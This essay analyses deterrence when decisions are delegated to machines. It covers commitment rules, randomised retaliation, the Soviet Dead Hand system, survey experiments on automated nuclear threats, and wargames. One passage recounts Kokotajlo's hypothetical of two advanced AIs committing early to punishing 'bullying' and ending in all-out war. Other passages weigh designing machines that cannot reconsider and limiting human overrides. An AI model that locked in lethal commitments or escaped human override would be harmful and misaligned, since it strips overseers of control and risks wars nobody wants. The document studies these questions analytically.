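During the 2026 war with Iran, Trump threatened to end a civilisation and then announced a two-week ceasefire. Washington Monthly (2026) rejects the idea that the threat worked, and quotes Representative Jim McGovern's remark that the Strait of Hormuz, which the ceasefire was meant to reopen, had been open before the bombing began. These are critics' judgements, and they cannot establish what a calmer president would have obtained. Trump did win some trade concessions from Britain, which Seitz and Talmadge attribute to American economic strength.

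### How much leverage a machine forgoes

All this evidence compares leaders who seem mad with leaders who seem normal. A normal prime minister can still lose her temper, and in Kreps and Wilson's model a small chance of that may be enough to deter challengers. McManus's results suggest that a normal leader seldom gains by seeming madder, but they do not show whether a state would lose anything by eliminating the chance of an angry response. No government has ever eliminated it, so there is no direct historical comparison.

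Judging by the model, the loss would be greatest against a long series of small challenges, where a 0.1% suspicion that the defender would fight irrationally can keep most challengers away. A machine that leaves no such doubt is therefore badly placed against salami tactics. It loses much less in a single crisis. An adversary that would gain as much from an unopposed challenge as it would lose in a fight is deterred only if it thinks a fight is more likely than not, and few leaders are hot-tempered enough to make a fight seem that likely.

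The calculation changes when a furious leader could use nuclear weapons. If the adversary stands to gain 10 and to lose 1,000, a chance of about 1% is enough to deter even a single challenge. Governments sometimes estimate the risk to be at least that high. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a report that American intelligence agencies once put the chance of Russia using a nuclear weapon as high as 50% if its lines in southern Ukraine collapsed. A calculating leader might also have considered a nuclear strike in that position, so this estimate does not measure the fear of irrationality alone.

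A human temper can protect its owner, but it leaves him worse off when it fails to deter. If Smith steals the briefcase anyway, a furious Jones ends up $100 worse off than a calm one, because he spends $300 to recover something worth $200. His temper saves him $200 whenever it deters Smith, so he gains on balance if it works more than a third of the time. Anger has to work much more often for a defender who would lose 30 by fighting to keep a slice of territory worth 5. It saves him 5 when it deters the adversary and leaves him 25 worse off than giving up the slice when it does not. If no further slices are at stake, anger has to work more than five times in six to be worth having.

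### Fear of a faulty or opaque machine

A machine might frighten people without being angry. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that the irrationality of a nuclear strike won't stop a computer from launching one unless its designers program it to take that into account. They tested whether this makes a threat more effective, with a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Participants first read a vague version of the warning, then an explicit nuclear threat in which either Putin kept control of the weapons or an AI system would launch them automatically if it detected a NATO attack.

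Among 800 members of the British public, the automated threat was more frightening. People who read it put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read the human-controlled threat, and more of them strongly opposed crossing Putin's line (20% versus 11%). In a second experiment, with about 1,060 people, Schwartz and Horowitz dropped the statement that a computer would make the final decision. The automated threat remained more believable than the human-controlled one, but it did not make people significantly more willing to back down.

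Schwartz and Horowitz then surveyed 117 British members of parliament, who read both explicit threats. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% for both, but their support for crossing the line was about 9 points lower when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate for the machine, since nobody can reason with a computer as they might with Putin. The MPs may also have thought it would be easier to explain to voters why they had backed down from a machine.

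Putin's system does not calculate whether a launch would be worthwhile, and he has announced exactly what will trigger it. The experiments therefore test the fear of a rigid machine more than the fear of an opaque or unreliable one. The closest evidence on unreliability comes from a question about how likely Russia was to launch by mistake even if NATO stayed behind the line. People in the first public sample put that chance about 13 points higher when the system was automated, but the MPs' estimates did not differ significantly.

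An adversary's fear that a machine will attack by mistake may not help the machine's owner. A threat gives the adversary a reason to comply only if complying makes an attack less likely. If the machine has a 2% chance of attacking by mistake in any crisis, whether or not the adversary complies, that risk gives the adversary no extra reason to comply. If the chance is 2% when the adversary complies and 5% when it provokes the machine, complying lowers the risk by three percentage points. For an adversary that would lose 1,000 in an attack, that reduces the expected loss by 30. For the same reason, McManus expects a leader who explodes only when provoked to do better than one who might explode at any time.

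An adversary that expects the machine to attack at random may decide to disable it first. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games in which Schneider and colleagues gave some players a way to exploit a cyber weakness in their opponent's nuclear command system. Many of those players used it, and in one scenario between 11% and 21% of the groups that had it launched a nuclear attack.

Opacity can help more than error because it leaves the adversary unsure what the machine will do if provoked. Present language models can be hard to predict and may even describe themselves that way, as Gemini did in Payne's simulated crises. But a model that is opaque to an adversary is usually opaque to its owner too. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack. Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided it was a false alarm and did not pass it on. An owner that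 put an opaque machine in Petrov's place could not be sure it would do the same.

An owner that wants doubt to deter adversaries could create it more safely by keeping a reliable machine's instructions secret. Hiding where the threshold lies does not protect small slices, but an adversary might leave them alone if it doubts that the machine has a threshold at all. At b = 0.5 and with ten challenges left, an adversary should stay away if it sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that the secret instructions are to fight every time. The doubt ends the first time the machine yields, because a machine with those instructions would have fought.

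## Response rules fixed in advance

Secret instructions to always fight protect a machine only while the adversary is unsure about them. If the machine will follow such instructions, its owner can publish them and let the adversary test a copy as often as it likes. The adversary would then stay away because it knew the machine would fight. This is the strongest reply to the argument that predictable machines are easier to bully, because a completely predictable machine can still reliably refuse to give in.

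### Choosing acts and choosing rules

The machine that lost its territory in twenty slices compared fighting with yielding each time and picked the smaller loss. Before the first slice, it could have compared response rules instead. If its rule is "always yield", it loses territory worth 100, but if its rule is "fight for every slice", it loses nothing, provided that the adversary knows the rule and would lose more in a fight than a slice is worth. The machine picks the second rule by the same arithmetic that led it to give up each slice, and it remains just as calm and predictable.

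The results differ because a rule can influence the adversary before it acts. Once the adversary has taken a slice, fighting can no longer deter that seizure, so the machine's calculation then includes mostly the losses from fighting. Similarly, a shop that prosecutes every shoplifter may spend far more on lawyers than a stolen chocolate bar is worth, but thieves would soon empty the shop if it prosecuted only when the goods were worth more than the legal fees.

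A fixed rule also blocks the earlier reasoning from the last slice back to the first. A machine that has to follow its rule makes no separate decision about the last slice, so the adversary can't count on it to yield on that slice.

### What committing first is worth

Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, compare a game in which two players choose at the same time with one in which a leader publicly commits to a strategy and the other player then makes a best response. The leader can commit to a random strategy, such as "fight with a probability of 20%". They prove that in generic two-player games, meaning those without special ties between payoffs, the leader does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

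If the leader commits to the strategy it plays in any Nash equilibrium, the other player can keep its own strategy, which is already a best response, and the leader gets the same result. If the other player has several equally good responses, the leader can usually adjust its probabilities slightly to make the one it wants strictly better. The leader can also commit to a different strategy, so it may do better than in the equilibrium. Where ties matter, the leader's result may fall anywhere in a range, but *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies (2017)* notes that this range is still more favourable than the corresponding range for Nash equilibria.

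In a game of chicken with a loss of 10 for a crash, the machine gets −1, −0.1 or +1, depending on the equilibrium. If it commits first to driving on, for example by throwing out its steering wheel, the adversary swerves and the machine gets +1. This tactic works as well for the machine as for an adversary trying to coerce it.

The leader may need to commit to a random strategy. Suppose a navy has one patrol boat and two harbours to guard. If it commits to guarding the northern harbour every night, smugglers will use the southern one, but if it commits to tossing a coin each evening, they face an even chance of meeting the boat at either harbour. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* shows that a leader who can make only certain kinds of commitment may do worse than in any equilibrium of the game without commitment. An owner that can install only a crude rule, such as "always retaliate", is therefore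 not guaranteed to gain from it.

The result also assumes that the other player sees the commitment, believes it and responds sensibly, and that the leader knows what the other player values. It applies to two players, and von Stengel and Zamir find that most of their conclusions no longer hold with three or more. If a machine has publicly committed to fighting its neighbour over any intrusion, a third state that wants the two to fight could stage an intrusion.

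### A rule that fights at random

A machine can deter slices without fighting for all of them. Suppose a slice is worth 5 to the adversary, and a fight costs the adversary 60 and leaves it without the slice. If the machine fights with probability r, the adversary can expect to gain

5(1 − r) − 60r.

This is negative when r is above 5/65, or about 7.7%. A machine that fights over one slice in twelve, chosen at random, therefore makes taking any slice a loss on average.

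A rule of always fighting would also keep the adversary away, but the machine would lose much more when people cross the border by accident. Suppose the machine loses 30 in each fight and there are ten accidental crossings. If it always fights, it loses 300. If it fights with a probability of 8%, it loses 24 on average, although it still has a 57% chance of at least one needless fight.

An adversary can get around a fixed threshold by taking smaller slices, but this does not work against a well-designed random rule. To deter the adversary from taking a slice it values at v, the machine has to fight with a probability above v/(v + 60), which is about 1.6% for a slice worth 1. If the probabilities were set exactly at these levels, an adversary that tried to take the whole territory would avoid a fight about one time in five, whether it took 20 slices worth 5 each or 100 slices worth 1 each.

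The owner has to estimate what the adversary stands to gain and lose. If the slice is actually worth 10 to the adversary, or the adversary would lose only 30 in a fight, the machine has to fight more than 14.3% of the time. If the owner has made both mistakes, it has to fight more than 25% of the time. A cautious owner would set the probability of fighting well above 7.7% and accept more fights started by accidents.

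The designers must also bind the machine to the result of the random draw. Suppose the adversary takes a slice anyway and the draw comes up "fight". The machine would now lose 30 by fighting to save 5. If it can still choose, it will ignore the draw, and an adversary with a copy of the machine will discover this in advance. The draw therefore has to trigger the response without a fresh calculation.

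The draw also has to be unpredictable. Computers often produce "random" numbers by applying a fixed procedure to a starting number, called a seed. An adversary that obtained the seed could work out which slices the machine would leave unanswered. The designers could prevent this by having the machine draw from a physical source, such as electronic noise, after each intrusion. The adversary may also suspect the owner of rigging the draw to avoid a fight. If the machine had an 8% chance of responding to each slice, it would leave thirty in a row unanswered only about 8% of the time, so an adversary that had taken thirty without a response would have reason to doubt the rule.

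### Can it be rational to carry out a failed threat?

A machine that fights because of a random draw seems to act against its own interests. The philosophers Gregory Kavka and David Gauthier disagreed about whether such an act can be rational, using nuclear retaliation as their main example.

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because spies would probably expose a bluff. If the attack came anyway, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, since retaliation would kill millions of innocent people. Kavka concludes that it can be right to form the intention even though it would be wrong to act on it. But a leader who is both rational and moral cannot form it, because she knows she would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate after an attack.

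Such a leader could try to make herself more vengeful. She could also hand the decision to what Kavka calls a "retaliation-agent", either a person known to be highly motivated to punish the attack or a machine programmed to retaliate automatically.

Kavka's *toxin puzzle* of 1983 raises the same problem without a war. A wealthy scholar will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you sincerely intend to drink a toxin tomorrow morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day, and you keep the money whether or not you drink it. Kavka thinks you would have no reason to drink it in the morning. If you know that, you can hardly intend at midnight to drink it.

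Gauthier (1994) thinks it is rational to drink the toxin. Someone who forms the intention and acts on it ends up with a million dollars and a day's illness, which is better than having neither. In *Assure and Threaten*, he calls it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

Gauthier defended nuclear deterrence on similar grounds in 1984, but withdrew part of that defence ten years later. He decided that a rational agent would not carry out a single failed threat, and so could not sincerely make one. His reason was that carrying out a failed threat normally leaves you worse off than if you had never made it, since the threat did not stop the other side and retaliating harms you further. Drinking the toxin, by contrast, leaves you better off than if you had never formed the intention to drink it.

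He still thought it could be rational to follow a policy of making and enforcing threats. A company that retaliates whenever a competitor cuts prices may lose money in one price war and still be better off than if it had never adopted the policy. The machine's rule can also leave it better off. Suppose the rule deters the adversary from taking ten slices, each worth 5 to the machine, before the machine has to fight over an eleventh. The machine loses 30 with the rule, but would have lost 55 without it.

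No such policy can justify what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat, which would bring utter disaster on the agent that carried it out. If the machine would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, a rule that protects a territory worth 100 can never save enough to make up for that loss. On Gauthier's later view, a rational machine could therefore commit itself to limited fights over slices but not to a nuclear war over them.

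If Kavka is right, the owner of a rational machine needs a device that stops it from reconsidering, whereas if Gauthier is right, a machine that reasons well will keep to a sensible policy without one. A designer could probably build a machine that reasons either way. An adversary with a copy of the machine can simulate a failed threat and watch what it does, without having to settle the dispute.

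Taking away the chance to reconsider can make retaliation more likely even if it improves deterrence. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, considers a machine that automatically launches missiles at an attacker. The machine makes an attack less likely because the threat is more credible, but if an attack comes, nobody can decide against retaliation. Suppose that without the machine there is a 2% chance of attack and the leader would retaliate half the time, so the chance of retaliation is 1%. With the machine, every attack leads to retaliation, so retaliation becomes less likely if the chance of attack falls to 0.5%, but more likely if it falls only to 1.5%.

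### What the Soviet Dead Hand automated

Perimeter, a Soviet system called Dead Hand in the West, is the best-known real approximation to a retaliation machine. It left the final decision to a human, although people often describe it as fully automatic.

According to Schwartz and Horowitz's *Delegating Destruction* (2026), once someone had activated the system, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for evidence of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found any, it checked for a working communications link to the Soviet leadership. If there was none, it treated the leaders as dead and passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

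Accounts differ on how many people staffed Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand" system. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* describes three duty officers and dates the start of operations to 1985. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, relaying a report in *Wired*, describes a single man with a launch button. According to Beudot, after a launch order Perimeter would have fired command missiles that broadcast launch codes to the surviving nuclear missiles, even if the crews of those missiles were dead.

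Dead Hand therefore automated the detection of an attack and the delivery of the order, but not the choice to retaliate. An officer in the bunker might have concluded that the sensors were wrong, as Petrov did in 1983, or seen no point in killing millions more people. But like a fixed rule, officers in a sealed bunker would have been very hard for an attacker to bargain with or frighten into holding back.

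The Soviet government also kept the system secret, so it could do little to deter an attack. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on nuclear command systems, later told a columnist that the secrecy was utter stupidity, according to West Hawaii Today (2012).

### Automated threats in surveys

Schwartz and Horowitz's surveys about a Russian invasion of Estonia are the closest test of how people respond to a fixed rule backed by nuclear weapons. Automating Putin's threat made the first group of British citizens significantly less willing to cross his line. It had no significant effect on the second group, who were not told that a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz had removed that statement because a real system might have an override. These results don't establish that the possibility of an override weakened the threat's effect, because the effect in the second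 group was still in the expected direction, and the MPs, who read the same softened wording, were significantly less willing to cross the line when the threat was automated.

Each MP surveyed read both threats in random order, whereas each member of the public read only one. Showing both gets more information from a small sample, but it can draw attention to the difference between the threats.

In the first survey, 42% to 47% of the public still supported crossing Putin's line, depending on which threat they read. Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected the automated threat to harden opinion against Russia in other ways, increasing support for military spending and for keeping Britain's nuclear weapons. They found no significant effect on either, perhaps because any explicit nuclear threat was enough to worry people.

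In this scenario the aggressor, Russia, seizes territory first and then uses the response rule to stop anyone from taking it back. A calculating machine on NATO's side that made each decision separately would compare the value of Estonia with the expected loss from a nuclear attack, and might well let Russia keep it. To avoid this, the machine's owner would need to have installed and announced its own rule before the invasion.

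### Proving that the rule is real

The survey participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the Russian system was switched on, but a real government would have to decide whether to believe such a claim. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an article about the experiments, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out that states are very unlikely to share the source code of an automated launch system, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. The defeats of KataGo suggest that this fear is reasonable. An owner that reveals everything to prove its machine will fight also lets an adversary look for situations in which the machine would fail to do so.

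A government may also try to gain leverage by bluffing that it has an automated system, without taking the risk of building one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that leaders could make such claims more believable by announcing the system publicly and staking their reputations on it, and they also mention demonstrations. An adversary's spies might find out whether the claims are true.

Schwartz and Horowitz think that a threat can work even when the other side has considerable doubt about it. This is plausible when the threatened loss is as great as a nuclear war, because even a small chance that the system is real and will launch can outweigh what the other side would gain by defying the threat.

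A random rule for small slices needs much more trust from the adversary than a rule of always fighting. If the machine fights with a probability of 8% but the adversary thinks there is only a 50% chance that anyone has installed the rule, the adversary expects a 4% chance of a fight and takes the slice. The owner could restore the 8% chance by doubling the probability to 16%, but the machine would then fight over twice as many accidents. A rule of always fighting would deter an adversary that was only 10% sure it existed.

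An adversary that has stolen a faithful copy of the machine can see for itself that the copy follows the rule, so the owner may have less to prove. The adversary still has to find out whether the real machine runs the same software and whether someone can switch it off.

### False alarms and staged attacks

A machine that follows its rule without exception will also follow it when its sensors are wrong. RAND examined three main ways Russia and the United States might enter a nuclear war by accident, and one was a false indication from Dead Hand of an attack. Johnson adds deliberate deception, such as an attack staged to look like someone else's work or false data planted in the machine's systems. If nobody can stop the machine, a hacker who fools it may be able to start a war that neither government wants.

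The more damage a rule does when a false alarm triggers it, the rarer false alarms must be for the rule to be worth having. Suppose an owner would lose 5 units a year to encroachments without a rule, and the rule prevents all of them. If a false alarm leads to a fight that does 30 units of damage, the rule is worth having as long as false alarms come less than once in six years on average. If a false alarm leads to a nuclear war that does 1,000 units of damage, they must come less than once in 200 years. Early warning systems gave false indications of nuclear attack more often than that, with several during the Cold War, which lasted less than fifty years.

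This limit resembles Gauthier's limit on rational threats, but it comes from the machine's mistakes rather than the logic of keeping one's word. A rule that calls for a small response, such as sanctions or seizing a ship, is much safer than one that calls for a war.

Even a machine with perfect sensors could help an adversary that wanted to fight. If the rule is public, the adversary knows exactly what will provoke a response and can provoke one when the owner's forces are badly placed. It may also be able to make the machine fire first and then present itself as the victim.

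### The person who can switch it off

Owners have good reason to keep an override, but it gives the adversary someone else to threaten. Suppose designers lock the machine into driving on in a game of chicken, but the prime minister can order it to swerve. The adversary throws out its own steering wheel and tells the prime minister. She loses 1 if she gives the order and 10 if she does not, so she gives it. Locking in the machine's response has achieved nothing, because the adversary is now playing against the prime minister.

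No automated launch system removes people completely. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that humans would have to build the system, turn it on and, if it had an override, choose not to use the override. They add that political leaders may be reluctant to give up personal control. An adversary could therefore believe everything a government published about its machine and still expect a frightened official to turn it off.

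An owner could delay the override so that a change to the rule takes effect only after, say, 30 days. The owner could then still correct a bad policy, but couldn't use the override to meet an ultimatum that expires sooner. A patient adversary could set a longer deadline. The delay would also be a problem in a false alarm, when someone may have to stop the response within minutes.

To handle false alarms, the owner could let duty officers cancel a response if they find that no attack has happened, but give them no authority to cancel it in response to a threat. An adversary that could reach the officers or their commanders might still frighten them into reporting a false alarm. The owner can reduce this risk by isolating the officers, as the Soviet Union did with its bunker, but isolation makes it harder for them to learn what has happened.

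### When both sides commit

Von Stengel and Zamir's result applies to a game with one leader. If both sides try to lead, each may commit before it learns what the other has done. In chicken, both drivers then throw out their steering wheels and crash.

Giving both sides the option to commit can make both worse off. Suppose that, before the game of chicken, each driver can secretly decide to lock the steering wheel, and each sees the other's decision only when it is too late to change its own. If only one locks the wheel, the other swerves. If both do, they crash. If neither does, they play the ordinary game and choose at random, so each loses 0.1 on average. Let p be the chance that the other driver locks the wheel. A driver's expected results are

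locking: 1 × (1 − p) − 10p = 1 − 11p

waiting: −1 × p − 0.1 × (1 − p) = −0.1 − 0.9p.

These are equal when p is about 0.11, so in the equilibrium where both drivers behave alike, each locks its wheel about 11% of the time. The overall chance of a crash rises from 1% to about 2%, and each driver's average loss rises from 0.1 to about 0.2. Each driver would like to be the only one able to lock the wheel, but both are better off when neither can than when both can.

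Kokotajlo's commitment races are a more general form of this problem. An agent that commits early can shape the choices of any consequentialist that later learns of the commitment. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit as soon as possible, before it has thought carefully or learned much about the others. All of them would do better if everyone waited and learned more, but an agent that waits alone risks having to accept the others' terms.

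Kokotajlo gives an example in which neither side sets out to exploit the other. Two advanced AIs each decide to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying slightly differently because they use different formulas for a fair division. When they meet years later, each treats the other's demand as bullying, and they end up in an all-out war. Two military machines could end up fighting in a similar way if each had a rule to defend its owner's fishing waters and the owners' maps overlapped. Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races will be a serious problem, but thinks the possible damage is great enough to justify much more work on them.

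One remedy is to make each rule depend on the other side's rule. For example, a machine could swerve if its opponent runs exactly the same program and drive on otherwise. Two such machines would both swerve, so each would get 0 instead of the average loss of 0.1 in the ordinary game. But the owners would have to show each other their software, and the machines could collide because of a trivial difference between programs meant to match. A more practical version would have to recognise different but compatible rules.

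Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, has proposed a rule for disagreements about fairness, which also uses a random draw. Suppose two states are dividing a yearly catch worth 10, and neither can fish without an agreement. The first thinks an even split is fair, but the second demands 6. The first accepts this demand with a probability just under five in six, so the second can expect slightly less than 5 and gains nothing by asking for more than an even split. If the second sincerely believes that 6 is fair and insists on it, the two still reach an agreement about five times in six, whereas they never would if the first always refused.

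Governments could also agree not to install the most dangerous rules. Schwartz and Horowitz propose a treaty among nuclear powers that bans automated nuclear launch, with each country writing the ban into its own law. They concede that compliance would be extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to verify. They also recommend that nuclear powers make their forces better able to survive a first strike, because a government confident it could retaliate has less reason to hand the decision to a machine.

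In territorial disputes, an owner can reduce the danger by limiting the rule to defending land it already holds. Two such rules can operate together because each lets the other side keep its own land, unlike two rules that demand the same island. If both sides claim to hold the same place, the owners would have to compare maps before switching the machines on.

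## Why predictable responses can calm a crisis

Some adversaries start wars to take something, but others fight because they expect an attack whatever they do, or because they mistake a precaution for preparation for war. A machine whose responses they can predict might prevent some wars caused by such fears and mistakes, but its owner has to weigh that benefit against what bullies could take by exploiting the same predictability.

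### A reason to comply

A threatened side has no reason to comply if it expects to suffer anyway. Suppose it would lose 100 in a strike and 10 by complying with a demand. An erratic leader strikes 50% of the time after defiance and 45% of the time after compliance. Complying reduces the expected loss from a strike by only 5, which is less than the 10 lost by complying, so the threatened side defies. A predictable machine strikes 30% of the time after defiance and 2% of the time after compliance. Complying now reduces the expected loss from a strike by 28, so the threatened side complies, even though the machine is less likely to strike than the leader.

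American threats have succeeded 18%, 29% or 31% of the time, depending on the count. Pauly (2025) argues in *The Art of Coercion* that powerful states often fail because their targets doubt the promise not to attack if they comply, rather than the threat itself. Steps that make a threat more believable tend to make that promise less believable, which he calls the assurance dilemma.

In May 2017 hackers linked to North Korea used a virus called WannaCry to lock the files on 230,000 computers, and demanded $300 to $600 from each victim. The hackers clearly weren't bluffing, but victims had little reason to expect that paying would get their files back. After a week only about 300 had paid, according to *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the last chapter of Pauly's book. Some of the others presumably had backups.

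Punishing a side that has complied usually gains nothing, so a calculating machine with no further aims would not do it. Pauly explains why governments sometimes do. They may want a pretext for war, or attach several demands to one punishment, so that meeting one demand brings no relief. They may lose control of their allies or legislators, or want more because of what they learn from a concession. Punishment can also follow compliance by accident. In 1940 a German commander threatened to bomb Rotterdam, and the city surrendered. His order to call off the raid reached the air base late, and the aircraft dropped sixty tons of bombs.

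A machine would remove only some of these dangers. It would not punish out of anger, and it might send a recall order faster, if its designers had made the strike recallable. But a machine that makes a new decision at each moment will demand more whenever a concession makes further demands worthwhile. An adversary could test a copy of the machine to check that it holds fire after compliance, but could not learn from the copy whether the owner planned to replace the machine next year.

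### What targets of threats believed

Pauly used archives, interviews and captured recordings to study how South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran responded to pressure over their nuclear programmes. In the 1990s Saddam Hussein concluded that no amount of cooperation would end the sanctions on Iraq. He told his advisers that they could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and stopped making concessions.

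Muammar Gaddafi feared that the United States and Britain would disarm Libya and then attack it. The two governments excluded people who might derail the talks and showed him how much they already knew about his weapons programme, so that admitting to it would reveal little. He gave it up in 2003. Eight years later, American and British aircraft helped overthrow him, and North Korean officials have since cited Libya as a reason to keep their own weapons.

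Pauly also blames a lack of assurance for the failure of the American oil embargo against Japan in 1941. Japan got about 80% of its oil from the United States, and Washington tried to "keep the Japanese guessing" about its policy. When Japanese negotiators offered concessions, President Franklin Roosevelt added conditions. Japan's leaders came to believe that the embargo would continue whatever they did, and chose war. Pauly accepts that no theory of coercion can fully explain the militaristic government's choice.

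In the Cuban missile crisis, President John F. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles. He also secretly offered to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Soviet archives suggest that Nikita Khrushchev was ready to settle for the no-invasion promise alone.

These histories show that assurance can matter, but Pauly had to judge from documents how believable each promise seemed at the time. An experiment can vary the promise and hold everything else constant. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro asked 1,028 Americans in 2018 to imagine a crisis in 2025. In this scenario, China demands that the United States recognise its claim to islands that Japan administers, and threatens to pressure American forces nearby. Some participants read that China had kept an earlier territorial agreement with Vietnam, and others read that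 it had later made further demands on Vietnam.

Participants who read that China had kept the agreement were about 13% less willing to resist. They were more confident that China would stop after getting the islands, and they found its threat just as believable. When the researchers described China as the stronger power in the region, participants believed its threat more and its promise less, but on balance they became more willing to give way.

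The participants were members of the public who read a short story, so governments may weigh a rival's record differently. But the result suggests that the owner of a machine can build a record of restraint without making its threats look empty.

### Responses an adversary can learn

An adversary can learn how to avoid punishment only if the response depends on its actions. In an example Pauly borrows from criminal law, robbers who faced the death penalty would have little more to lose by killing their victims. Similarly, a machine that responds to a border crossing with full force has nothing left to deter an invasion.

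The response also has to end when the behaviour improves. Pauly cites research by Andrew Miller which found that when the International Criminal Court indicts people linked to armed groups, those groups attack civilians much less at first. If the court does not lift the indictments, the attacks return to their earlier level. A machine could apply and lift penalties more consistently than a court or a cabinet, so an adversary might need fewer crises to learn the pattern.

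A calculating machine would also be harder to provoke. In survey experiments, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang found strong evidence that threats can provoke people into standing firm, probably because of concerns about honour, vengeance and reputation. A calculating machine would not act out of honour or vengeance, so an insult would not make it escalate. Its own threats could still anger the people on the other side.

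### Fear of a surprise attack

Two states that both prefer peace can still go to war if each fears that the other will attack first. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) shows how a small amount of fear can spread.

In their model, two sides choose at the same time whether to attack or hold back. Suppose a side loses c whenever it attacks, gains 1 if its attack surprises a side that is holding back, and loses 10 if it is taken by surprise itself. The table shows one side's result.

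| | Other side attacks | Other side holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | −c | 1 − c |
| **Hold back** | −10 | 0 |

Each side knows its own c but not the other's, which could be anything from 0 to 8 with equal likelihood. A side with a c below 1 attacks whatever it expects, so each side sees at least a one-in-eight chance of an attack. If F is the chance that the other side attacks, attacking is the better choice when

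c < 1 + 9F.

With F at one in eight, every side with a c below 2.125 attacks, including many that would have preferred peace. This raises F to about 27%, so every side with a c below about 3.4 attacks. After three more rounds of this reasoning, every side attacks, although seven in eight would have held back if they had been sure the other side would too.

A transparent machine can stop the spiral. Suppose the adversary can see that the machine's c is 6 and that its rule is never to attack first. The adversary then has no reason to attack out of fear, and attacks only if its own c is below 1. There is a one-in-eight chance of that, so the machine loses 1.25 on average by holding back. Without the rule, both sides might still attack even if the adversary knew the machine's c, because the adversary could work out that a machine expecting an attack would rather attack than be surprised.

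Predictable plans can also cause the fear. Baliga and Sjöström recount that the great powers' military plans before the First World War more or less guaranteed that mobilisation by one country would start a general war. Germany's plan required it to defeat France within six weeks, before Russia could fully mobilise. When Russia mobilised in 1914, Germany attacked France, despite Russian assurances that the mobilisation was not directed against Germany. A machine that always struck as soon as its adversary mobilised would be as predictable and dangerous as those plans.

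Knowing a rival's decision rule can also make its precautions easier to interpret. In October 1950, American troops crossed the 38th parallel into North Korea. Cebul and colleagues cite the political scientist Thomas Christensen, who argues that the advance convinced Mao Zedong that the Americans would fight China too, whatever they promised. If a machine had commanded the advance and Mao could have tested a copy of it, he might have found out where it would stop, though he would still have had to trust the American government to let it stop there.

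### Baliga's case against keeping enemies guessing

Sandeep Baliga, an economist at Northwestern University, thinks predictability usually helps in national security. In Kellogg Insight's *Is an Unpredictable Leader Good for National Security?* (2017), he explains that bluffing at random works in poker because one player's gain is another's loss. War destroys things that both sides value, so both can gain if each knows how to avoid provoking the other.

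Baliga compares a state that makes threats to an employer who wants a salesman to work hard. A bonus gives the salesman a reason to work only if it depends on his sales. If the employer decides the bonus by tossing a coin, the salesman can stay at home and have the same chance of getting it. Similarly, an adversary has no reason to restrain itself if a leader might do something crazy regardless of what it does. Baliga says that a leader who acts crazy only towards adversaries that defy him is no longer mad. This argument fits McManus's finding that leaders with a strong reputation for madness attract more challenges.

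An employer who breaks a contract can be taken to court. States have no comparable court, so Baliga thinks they need a reputation for keeping their word even more than employers do. His argument does not rule out a machine that randomly fights over one in twelve slices of territory, because its adversary can still avoid a fight by taking nothing.

Baliga also warns that no single model of the world always works, and his own research includes a case in which uncertainty keeps the peace. Suppose a small country may have weapons of mass destruction and does not know whether a larger rival is greedy or fearful. A greedy rival attacks if it puts the chance that the country is armed below 30%, and a fearful one attacks if it puts the chance above 50%. If the chance is 40% and the country refuses inspections, neither type attacks. If inspectors settled the question, a greedy rival would attack if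 they found no weapons, and a fearful one would attack if they found some.

Baliga and Sjöström (2008) argue in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* that ambiguity about arsenals reduces the incentive to acquire weapons, but can lead to serious mistakes because it hides information. A machine's owner could keep their arsenal secret and still publish how the machine will respond to an attack.

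### Two early wargames

CSIS tested whether knowing more about a rival's AI makes experienced people more cautious. In its 2023 games, 29 players made decisions for Green, a fictional nuclear power whose ally was in a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple. CSIS randomly split the players into two groups and gave them the same briefing, except that only one group learned about Purple's AI capabilities. Purple followed a script that escalated from a crisis to limited missile strikes and finally to widespread conventional attacks, including some on Green's early-warning radars.

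The groups did not differ significantly in their initial strategy, the parts of Purple's military networks they chose to attack, or how they rated the risk of nuclear war. Players in both groups combined diplomacy with other kinds of pressure. The less informed group wanted each side to understand the other's AI, because its members thought this would make the crisis more stable.

The less informed group also did more to test its rival. In the first round, 60% of its choices were moderate, compared with 36% in the informed group, which more often chose the mildest signals. In the final round, the informed players preferred limited strikes, while the less informed players chose a significantly more aggressive conventional response, arguing that they had to "escalate to de-escalate".

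This result gives some support to the idea that ignorance about a rival's machines makes people more aggressive. But the players discussed the crisis within their groups, so their choices were not independent, and a single significant result among several comparisons could be due to chance. The AI was also only a description in a briefing, and knowing how much AI a rival uses is much less informative than being able to predict what it will do.

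RAND's 2020 exploratory study used a wargame in which players controlled AI and autonomous systems. To signal resolve, players changed how much autonomy they gave these systems. The systems' speed led to unintended escalation. Even an adversary that can predict a machine perfectly may be unable to prevent a war if the machine acts before anyone has time to use the prediction.

RAND also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, perhaps because attacking them would kill people. One game is weak evidence for these conclusions. More recent studies, such as Payne's, have tended to use language models as players rather than ask people how they would deal with a machine.

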